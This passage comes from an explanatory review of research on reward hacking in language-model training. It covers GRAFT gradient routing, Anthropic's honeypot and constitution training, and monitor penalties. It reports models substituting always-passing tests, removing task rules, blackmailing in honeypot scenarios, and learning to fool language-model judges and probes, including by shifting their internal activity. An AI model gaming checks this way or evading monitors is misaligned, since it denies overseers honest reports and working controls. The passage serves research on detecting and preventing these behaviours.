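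3. Unmarked attempts update both adapters. Marked attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also trains on some tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter. Ideally these tasks offer no way to hack.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

The doubling in the third step compensates for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, training would push less strongly towards detected hacks than towards undetected ones, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

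Ward and colleagues also change the average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. Suppose two marked hacks and one unmarked honest answer earn 1, and an unmarked failure earns 0. The usual average, of all four, is 0.75, which would give the honest answer an advantage of +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The retain adapter, which learns only from the two unmarked attempts, would then receive mostly negative updates. GRAFT instead subtracts the average of the unmarked attempts, 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

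They tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle from Li and colleagues' experiments, in which the model returns both its solution and the test for it. The monitor caught every attempt to substitute a test that always passes. It never caught two other hacks: removing the rule that each number be used once, and swapping in an easier problem. At the start, the model, Qwen3-8B, hacked in 4.7% of attempts.

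Penalizing marked attempts eliminated the substituted tests, but the model learned to remove the rule instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags would have preferred this model to those trained with the other standard methods. With GRAFT, the model substituted tests in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts. On a version of the problems that offered no way to hack, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

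This result depends on the routing as well as the deletion. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time.

GRAFT also prevented hacks the monitor could not detect, even though these update the retain adapter as well. One likely reason is that detected and undetected hacks earn the same reward, so training does not push the policy to switch from one to the other. Substituting the test was already the most common hack, and training reinforced it more often. The undetected kinds never became common enough to change the retain adapter much.

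This cannot explain every result, because in some of the smaller experiments undetected hacks remained common during training but still largely disappeared after the deletion. Perhaps the forget adapter had learned a general tendency to hack, so the retain adapter learned much less from the undetected hacks than it otherwise would have. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence for this.

GRAFT can fail when the monitor misses the most common hack. In one small experiment, a model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its sums. GRAFT worked when the monitor detected "indeed". When the researchers switched the monitor to detect only the words it had previously missed, the trained model hacked about 60% of the time. The untrained model had used "indeed" far more often than the other words, so the monitor probably missed most of the hacks after the switch.

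The method also cannot teach a skill that the model never practises. In a sorting task, the model learned to copy the unsorted list on every prompt, including those where copying earned nothing. Because it had not practised sorting, deleting the forget adapter could not make it sort. Useful skills may end up partly in the forget adapter, because honest attempts train both adapters.

Ward and colleagues then applied the idea to Qwen3-32B, training it on recorded attempts by other models. They labelled only a fifth of the recorded hacks. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the trained version cheated on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained version. Without that prompt, most of the methods they compared kept cheating below about 5%, so GRAFT's advantage was less clear. They ran the training only once for each method.

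The researchers chose monitors with simple blind spots and tasks where penalties fail, so their results do not show how often developers would need GRAFT. GRAFT also requires some labelled hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that needs none. It suppressed about 63% of hacking, while versions that used labels suppressed nearly all of it.

### Teaching the principle instead of the test

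A developer can also write new training examples in response to an audit. Suppose an audit finds that a model overstates the benefits of drugs. Training the model on thousands of corrected drug reviews might improve its audit score while it still overstates results in education research. Examples that explain why a review must report weak evidence as weak may improve its reviews in more fields.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared these approaches at Anthropic. Their tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. They also tried a different kind of data, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

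| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned responses on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored similarly but differed on a separate audit. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits, while the model trained to give advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's general alignment assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. After such training, a low honeypot score may show only that the model has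 learned to handle honeypots.

A released model showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training Anthropic had revised more broadly. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

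Unfamiliar scenarios helped little unless the examples were also well reasoned. To produce the advice data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, 19% of the trained model's honeypot responses were misaligned, barely fewer than before training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. In smaller models, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to teach harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that this training would stop a model from learning to hack tasks that give reward for hacking. Anthropic did not test whether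 the gains from the fixes its automated researchers found would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Teaching can still lead to evasion if the developer keeps choosing the examples that most improve the results of one audit, as happened when Chen and colleagues' agents worked from a single benchmark. Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypots to compare many sets of data, so the separate assessment is better evidence of improvement than the honeypot results.

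Xiaomi's team taught MiMo more directly, before reinforcement learning. They collected cases in which earlier versions hacked, had the model identify and correct the faulty reasoning, and trained it on the corrected versions. They report that this improved its alignment. Since the examples came from known hacks, the strongest test would be whether the model also avoids unfamiliar ones.

### Penalising flagged outputs

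A penalty is the most direct way for an audit's verdict to influence the weights. It can work well if the monitor's mistakes are random. In Wong and colleagues' programming environment, a flag subtracts 3 points. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, whatever the program looks like. A hack then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. If honest attempts solve 35% of the problems, they average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so training favours honest work.

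The policy can learn to cause a real monitor's mistakes, and a hack that the monitor reliably misses still earns all 3.5 points. Wong and colleagues found that artificial monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. With an ordinary penalty from a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in hacking.

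The policy learned to fool the judge with simple tricks, such as adding explanations after the code and printing test cases with reassuring labels. The explanations appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with one, while the printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The policy evaded the probe first by using hacks that the probe already missed, then by changing its internal activity so that the probe responded less. Ordinary penalties were enough to cause this change, even though training never adjusted the weights directly against the probe's output.

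Increasing the monitor's share of the total reward did not solve the problem. Hacking became dominant in fewer runs, but the policy's internal activity also changed more. With a double-strength penalty proportional to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

Wong and colleagues used these results to design better interventions for two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems, chose a more capable judge, and replaced the probe's penalty with screening. In medical conversations, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both monitors reduced hacking to about the level of a model trained without that incentive. When the model wrote biographies and could earn reward by inventing details, the judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but the probe by only 9. The probe caught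 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

Xiaomi used a mild penalty in its large run. For many programming tasks, a grading agent compared all the attempts at a problem. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero, as for a failed attempt. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. Li and colleagues found that treating caught hacks as failures did not reliably stop hacking once it was established, so Xiaomi's earlier repairs may have contributed much of the benefit by keeping hacks rare.

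The 2% figure excludes hacks that the grader missed. Assuming no false alarms, it would mean that 4% of attempts were hacks if the grader caught half of them, and 20% if it caught a tenth. The grader's verdict was also part of the reward, so the count could have stayed low because the policy learned to hide its hacks. Xiaomi's offline audits help because they can reveal exploits that the grader does not recognise.

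Such an audit needs to use a substantially different check from the grader's. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language-model judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, although the policy had never trained against them. Running the original tests would still have exposed the hacks. The equivalent for a literature review is to open the studies it cites.
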